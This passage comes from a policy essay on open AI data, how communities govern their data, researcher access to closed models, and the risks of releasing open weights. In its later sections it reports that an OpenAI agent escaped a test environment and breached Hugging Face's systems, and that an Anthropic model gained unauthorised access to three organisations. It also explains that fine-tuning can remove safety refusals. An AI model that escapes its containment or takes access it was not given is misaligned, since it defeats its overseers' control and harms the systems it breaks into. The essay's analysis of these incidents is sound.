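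*Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduced TinyComma, a smaller follow-up to Comma with 1.8 billion parameters, trained only on Common Pile data. The results followed the same pattern, with TinyComma the best open model of its size in the tests but behind models trained on legally riskier text. Openly licensed data can therefore produce useful small models, but nobody has shown that it can produce a model close to the best commercial ones.

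The supply is smaller outside English. *The German Commons* (Gienapp et al., 2025) describes a collection of 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper et al., 2026) includes 36 billion Dutch tokens that no other LLM training collection contained, much of it obtained by working with the organisations that held the text or by generating more. Dutch has over 20 million speakers, so a language with a few thousand will have far less to draw on.

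An open licence doesn't settle Odrozek's question about consent either. Kandpal and colleagues say that people who chose one may not have had LLM training in mind. The Common Pile keeps to the permission they gave, which is better than ignoring it, but nobody went back to ask them about LLM training.

### An invented example

Suppose a radio station serves 15,000 speakers of a minority language. Over several years, 300 listeners record 400 hours of stories and conversation for its archive, and developers want to use the recordings to build speech recognition. Developers could get them in three ways: a company scrapes the station's website, the station publishes everything under an open licence, or the station shares the recordings on conditions through the Mozilla Data Collective. Data owners can create, curate and control datasets on the Collective, according to the Open Source Initiative's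 *Beyond Extraction*. In this example, the station's conditions are free access for schools and researchers, a charge for companies and a ban on voice cloning.

| | Who decides | Who can inspect the recordings | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped | The company | Anyone while the site stays open, but only the company knows what it used | The company, and speakers if it builds something they want |
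| Openly licensed | The station, once, at release | Anyone | Anyone, including companies that give nothing back |
| Shared on conditions | The station, for each kind of use | Anyone the station admits | Approved users, and the community if the station passes on the fees |

The third route gives the community the most control, but mainly through the station. A listener who objects to the voice-cloning rule, or thinks the fees are too low, has no more power than before unless the station gives listeners a vote. The station could turn away a linguist who suspects that the archive leaves out one of the dialects. If a company trains a model and then breaks the rules, the station has to find out, prove it and perhaps sue. An open licence avoids most of that work, and a volunteer might build a free dictionary that the station would never have thought to commission.

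But if the listeners would record family stories only on condition that strangers couldn't clone their voices, the station would have to choose between a restricted archive and no archive.

### Whether restricted data can be open

The Open Knowledge Foundation's definition, which both the dataset paper and the Common Pile follow, requires that anyone can use the material for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative sets the same requirement for AI systems. Anything released with a rule against voice cloning or commercial use does not meet this requirement, even if there is a good reason for the rule.

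In December, Odrozek listed openness and cultural preservation as competing interests, which implies that a community gives up some of one to get more of the other. The paper she co-wrote goes further and asks whether builders should rethink openness and "introduce access limitations" to prevent exploitation, but it doesn't answer the question.

Others have been readier to move away from the strict view, at least for data. Tarkowski (2025), in *Data Governance in Open Source AI*, calls for a shift from open data to data commons. Open Source Initiative's *A data pathway to building public AI* recommends sharing as much as possible, with controlled access where a commons needs protection. According to Creative Commons' *How to keep the internet human* (2026), a commons, unlike a free-for-all, has always needed shared rules. Running costs are another reason to move away from the strict view.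 Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Navigating the paradox of open* (2026) reports that AI crawlers are raising these costs for open projects, many of which depend on volunteers.

These are good arguments for restricting some data, but they don't show that restricted data is open. The strict definition is useful because it lets a developer combine 30 sources, as the Common Pile does, without asking 30 owners for approval. If each source had its own list of forbidden uses, all of those lists would apply to the combined dataset. A looser definition would also help the companies that Odrozek and Baack criticise. Meta's licence for Llama restricts who may use some of its models, and if a community's restrictions are compatible with openness, it's hard to explain why Meta's aren't. It would be clearer to call Te Hiku Media's data community-governed and defend the restrictions on their merits.

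### Who can afford to ask permission

A more practical objection is that requiring everyone to negotiate for data favours whoever has the most money and lawyers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, *The Times*, *Le Monde* and several other papers allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked its competitors', which they attribute to licensing deals. The newspapers had consented, and their consent gave an advantage to one of the companies whose power Odrozek wants to check.

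Baack and colleagues report that leading companies can strike exclusive data deals worth hundreds of millions, and they ask how cultural institutions could contribute to open projects instead. Conditions on data use can add to large companies' advantage, even when a community means to favour small users. For example, data that is free only for non-commercial use can't go into the Common Pile, but a large company can buy a separate licence to it.

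A community could reduce the problem by refusing exclusive deals and publishing standard terms, with prices that depend on the size of the buyer. A small developer could then accept the terms without paying for a negotiation. The community would earn less than it might from a single rich customer, so somebody would have to persuade or pay it to turn that customer down.

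## Whether outside scrutiny requires open models, and what open release risks

A community that controls who may use its data can turn away critics as well as companies, and AI companies have the same power over their models. Odrozek wants outsiders to be able to check AI systems, but she has said little about how they should do it.

In her talk with Baack, she listed "transparency for accountability" among the principles behind the dataset convening, and said open-source communities should become labs that "openly invite critical research". She comes closest to calling for audits, meaning structured checks by people who didn't build the system, in the abstract for her November 2025 talk at the OFA Symposium. There she blames secrecy about training data for "opaque systems we can't audit" and for biases that nobody can trace. She doesn't say who should audit these systems or what powers auditors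 would need. In her four NGI posts and her half of the talk with Baack, she doesn't ask companies to give researchers access to closed models.

Her team at Mozilla also published *AI Transparency in Practice* (Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky, 2023), which surveyed 52 people who build AI systems and interviewed seven more, all with experience of making AI transparent. Only 19 people finished the survey, so its percentages rest on few answers. Of the 25 who answered one question, 68% thought the measure their system optimised matched its stated goal. The builders also said their leaders rarely made transparency a priority, partly because the law put little pressure on them. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky treat transparency as a means to an end, and warn that badly designed disclosure can overwhelm people or give them an illusion of control. They add that outside audits are possible only if auditors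 can get the information they need.

### Studying open systems as stand-ins

Baack proposes studying systems that are already open. He argues that open and closed models have similar designs and that their makers prepare data in similar ways, so a researcher who sees where people made decisions in an open project knows where to look in a closed one.

He gives three reasons for the similarity. Before ChatGPT, companies like OpenAI published more of their work to attract top researchers, and open projects copied it. EleutherAI, for example, built the Pile to replicate GPT-3's training data. Large companies also keep open projects compatible with their own tools, as Meta does through PyTorch. Finally, challengers such as DeepSeek publish technical advances for competitive reasons.

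Audits of open data have exposed harmful content. In Mozilla's podcast episode *With AIs Wide Open* (2023), the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane describes finding child abuse, genocide and pornography in large datasets taken from the internet. Her team's audits of a leading image dataset documented so much racism and sexism that its maintainers withdrew it after decades of use. Most LLMs draw on the same handful of sources, usually including Common Crawl, so a problem in an open copy has probably reached closed models too. But these datasets are so large that independent researchers often have the resources to check only samples.

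The argument is weaker for the best models of 2026. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and a company's disclosures from then are a poor guide to how it trains models now. Researchers also have to choose between two imperfect substitutes for closed models. The strongest open-weights models are close to the closed leaders in ability but, on Mozilla's evidence, lack the information about training data needed to study the decisions Baack has in mind. Models with fully published data, such as Comma, are far smaller and were trained on far less text. A problem found in either kind is a good reason to suspect the same problem in a closed model, but somebody still has to test the closed model to find out.

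Some of what shapes a chatbot's answers is outside the model. In *Open it up*, a summer 2026 interview in the Artifacts newsletter, Mozilla's Krikorian cited a study in which popular chatbots sometimes answered requests for buying advice with a sponsored link, and he gave this as a reason to want AI that people can inspect. A reader replied that a sponsored link almost never comes from the weights. It comes from the company's instructions to the model or from the software that finds and ranks products, and companies don't publish either when they release weights. The reader is right, and the same is true of most of the filters and hidden instructions in a commercial chatbot, which outsiders can study only in the product itself.

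### Getting into closed systems

*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) gives the fullest account of how companies treat outside researchers. Mozilla commissioned the study from AWO, a data rights agency. The acknowledgments name several reviewers, but not Odrozek. Harrington and Vermeulen interviewed researchers and compared the published policies of six developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection. They did most of the work in March and April 2024 and updated their comparison that August.

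They found that developers controlled access and could favour research that suited them. OpenAI took four to six weeks to process applications for free use of its models and didn't reply to unsuccessful applicants. Anthropic gave approved safety researchers $1,000 of credit but no exemption from its usage policy, even though testing a model's safeguards often means asking it for things the policy forbids. Under a US government scheme, Anthropic also offered ten researchers access for climate projects but ruled out any evaluation of its model, Claude.

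Four of the six companies had also suspended researchers' accounts, and Midjourney had repeatedly deleted the accounts of people testing whether its image generator infringed copyright. None clearly promised to protect good-faith safety research from legal action, although OpenAI did so for security research and Anthropic did so in part. Companies changed their models without clearly saying so, which made results hard to reproduce, and none shared information about how people used its products.

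Harrington and Vermeulen recommend that companies do seven things. Companies should subsidise access, give researchers a fast way to appeal against suspensions, promise not to pursue good-faith testers, and label model versions clearly and keep them stable. They should also give vetted researchers deeper access, support projects in which users donate their chats for research, and publish regular transparency reports. The eighth recommendation is that governments set up an independent body to choose the researchers.

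For deeper access, Harrington and Vermeulen draw on Bucknall and Trager's *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), which proposes a special research interface. Researchers could use it to fine-tune a model, see the probabilities behind its answers and compare it with related models, without getting a copy of the weights. Harrington and Vermeulen also sensibly warn that anyone testing the safety of a product on the market should use the public version, because the company could otherwise give researchers a slightly different model from the one its customers get.

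Some of this evidence is old, but the pattern persisted a year later. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) listed Anthropic's $1,000 credits under standard usage policies and found no mentoring or funding for outside safety researchers at DeepSeek. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a company can be open in that sense and still do little to help people who want to check its work.

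Giving third parties access to closed models for evaluation also creates risks. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, held workshops on these risks and matched types of access to the dangers each creates. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, look at how to widen access for one of the most sensitive kinds of test.

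The best evidence that this route can work comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In 2024, according to Harrington and Vermeulen, companies had failed to give the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, models before release, despite having promised to. On 1 December 2026 it reported on tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their safeguards off. Both models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, though the network had no active defenders and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. The institute learned this about two closed models without anyone publishing their weights, but few university researchers or campaigners could get the same access.

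### The OpenAI dismissals

Outside evaluators also depend on what a company's staff are allowed to tell them. OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", the Associated Press reported. The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety.

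Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Korbak replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public accounts don't settle who is right. OpenAI may have had good reasons to protect some of the information, and evaluators can't do their work if staff are afraid to talk to them. But OpenAI wrote the policies, investigated the alleged breach and decided the penalty. Harrington and Vermeulen wanted an independent body to share that kind of control. *Model access for third parties* argues that outsiders such as METR should have the same access to models as people inside the companies. That would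 help, but evaluators would still need staff to explain what they were looking at.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, including a description of their datasets and how they processed them, and to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Under the Act's timetable, these duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on sale then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2026. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the documentation unless their models pose a systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary.

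A summary can show the public which large sources a developer used, but it reveals much less than the open datasets Odrozek wants. The Act also requires testing and risk assessment for models it classes as posing systemic risk, but as Harrington and Vermeulen point out, it doesn't set minimum conditions for outside researchers.

They suggest borrowing from another EU law, the Digital Services Act, which lets researchers request data from very large online platforms. A platform can refuse only if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information. The law may already cover AI features on the largest platforms. A similar rule for AI developers would do more for independent scrutiny than another voluntary programme, because a company couldn't turn researchers down just for being critical of it.

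### What changes when the weights are public

If a company publishes a model's weights, researchers no longer need the company's permission to study it. They can test the model as often as they like, look inside it and keep the same version for years. The company also loses control over how everyone else uses the model.

A company that runs its own model can screen requests, spot suspicious patterns in an account's activity, ban the user and change the model overnight. Bucknall and Trager say this makes misuse substantially easier to prevent. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can run a private copy that the company can't monitor, update or take back. Safety training doesn't solve this, because a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is part of the weights. Someone who has the weights can train the model further on examples in which it complies, at a tiny fraction of the original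 cost. By 2023, GPT4All, a project for running chatbots on ordinary computers, offered models with and without training against offensive output.

David Evan Harris, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, describes the worry about open release in the same podcast episode as Birhane. He has a long history with open source, but says Meta's Llama was a turning point for him, because an intelligence agency with good engineers could use such a model for a large disinformation campaign. Birhane also wants a balance between open and closed, although she argues for open datasets. The foundation's online library credits Odrozek on that season of the podcast, so she helped bring the case against open weights to Mozilla's audience, but the credit doesn't show whether she agrees with it.

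Mozilla's 2023 *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* gives its position, and 1,821 people signed it. The 82 names at the top include Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, and Biderman, but not Odrozek. The statement concedes that people can abuse open models, but argues that people abuse closed ones too and that openness makes technology safer. Mozilla's 2024 paper makes the same argument. The signatories call the idea that tight corporate control is the only protection "naive at best, dangerous at worst". Surman (2023) argued the same position in *AI Insight Forum*, a submission to the US Senate that November, and Mozilla complained in its summary of "speculative fears" about misuse.

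The comparison with older technology has a weakness. Developers can fix a flaw found in open-source software, and users have a reason to install the fix. If someone finds that an open model will help write malware, the developer can release a safer version, but criminals will keep using the old one. Scrutiny still makes the flaw public and may help with the next model, but it doesn't fix the copies already in use.

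### Marginal risk and the evidence from 2026

A better version of Mozilla's argument uses marginal risk, the danger that releasing a model adds beyond what existing tools allow. An open model that writes phishing emails adds very little risk if criminals can get the same emails from a search engine or a closed chatbot. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) used this test in comments to the US government, comparing open models with closed ones and with the internet. It warned against regulating open models broadly on the basis of speculative risks.

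Mozilla (2024) joined CDT in asking the White House and Congress for caution. It also drew on the Columbia Convening, a meeting on openness and AI whose findings it published that March. According to Mozilla's *Library*, Udbhav Tiwari's policy summary separately considers the risks and benefits of opening different parts of an AI system. This is useful because publishing a dataset and publishing a powerful model's weights are very different decisions. Windows Central's *Mozilla says openness in AI models and systems is the key* reports that the convening's paper criticised claims about the dangers of open models for often lacking "concrete or rigorous evidence", and that supporters of openness had no clear plan for achieving the benefits they promised.

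Marginal risk is the right thing to measure, but the result depends on the baseline. Each open release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next, so ten releases could each add little enough risk to pass the test and still add a lot together. An unprotected open model also adds more risk as companies with closed models get better at blocking misuse.

The evidence on hacking has changed most since 2024. No model had beaten the UK institute's small, weakly defended test network until Claude Mythos Preview did in April 2026. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra was getting through the hardest network at a median cost of $168. If the six-to-seven-month lag that Epoch AI found on cyber tasks applies to these tests, models that anyone can download may be reaching the April level about now and could reach the December level by the summer of 2027. That risk is hard to call speculative, although real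 companies have people defending their networks and the test network didn't.

The evidence on biology is less clear. A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026, found that help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether 153 novices completed a core set of laboratory tasks. That is reassuring about those models, but today's best open models are stronger. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the company's threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons. An open model of similar ability would need much better evidence of safety than a trial of earlier models.

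Less dramatic harm is already happening. Artifacts reports that tools hosted on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, undress women in pictures and, in 6.7% of prompts, children. Users don't have to trick their way past any safeguards.

Closed models have been dangerous too. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. These incidents support Mozilla's point that corporate control does not guarantee safety. But OpenAI could stop its agent, while nobody could stop every copy of a downloaded model.

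In response to the Hugging Face breach, Nvidia, Mozilla and others formed an alliance to develop open security tools. Krikorian told Artifacts that all these technologies can be used for good or harm, and that banning open models wouldn't stop bad actors but would leave much of the internet ignorant of the technology until something went wrong. His argument is strong for models that are already public, including Kimi K3, since defenders need to know what attackers can use. It is weaker for a model whose developer hasn't yet decided whether to publish it, because a delay of even a few months would let software companies use the closed version to find and fix their own weaknesses first.

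On present evidence, developers should withhold the weights of models that can carry out serious cyberattacks until they know how much releasing them would add to the risk. Most open models, and nearly all open datasets, pose nothing close to that danger.

### Where Odrozek stands

Odrozek hasn't taken a side on any of this in her posts or in her talk with Baack. Neither the posts nor the talk covers catastrophic risk, such as an AI-assisted pandemic or the loss of human control over AI. She comes closest in her first NGI post, where she asks how public AI can ensure "safety and accountability" and, without giving details, mentions security as a reason to keep some systems out of private hands.

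The harms she does describe are corporate control, the exploitation of people who supply data, and emotional dependence. *When AI Feels Human* (kaodro, 2024), posted on 16 December, is about the last of these. She describes friends who use chatbots as coaches, and one who turns to a chatbot when her therapist isn't available. She thinks AI can help in these ways but worries that companies deliberately blur the line between machine and companion. People have grieved when a company changed their AI partner, and the same attachment could make political or commercial manipulation more effective. The post relies on anecdotes, and she says her proposals came off the top of her head and need much deeper research.

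Odrozek proposes binding global standards to limit how human an AI system may seem. She also proposes that companies look for ways to make money that don't invite manipulation, and asks whether to ban advertising in conversations that could be part of a relationship. Under her third proposal, a data commons with strict protection would govern the data from these conversations, or the data would stay private on the user's own device.

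With open weights, people can run an AI companion on their own computers, where they can keep their conversations private and no company can change the companion's personality overnight. But Odrozek's standards would be hard to enforce on those copies, and someone could adapt the same model to manipulate lonely people. She doesn't discuss this conflict.

Odrozek's case for open data doesn't depend on releasing the weights of the most capable models. In her December post on datasets, she writes that "openness alone is insufficient", and everything she asks for concerns how people collect, govern and share data. A developer could publish its training data and let contributors help set the rules, while still offering a dangerous model only through an interface and giving independent auditors internal access. Others could train a model on the same data, but very few organisations have the computing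 power to train a frontier model.

Odrozek's hopes for public AI are harder to separate from the question of open release, because she wants public AI to be open access. Bloom, her example of an open model, is far too weak to raise the concerns that GPT-6.2 Astra does. If governments paid for a public model that matched the best commercial ones, as some supporters of public AI propose, they would have to decide whether to publish its weights. She hasn't explained in her work so far how they should decide.
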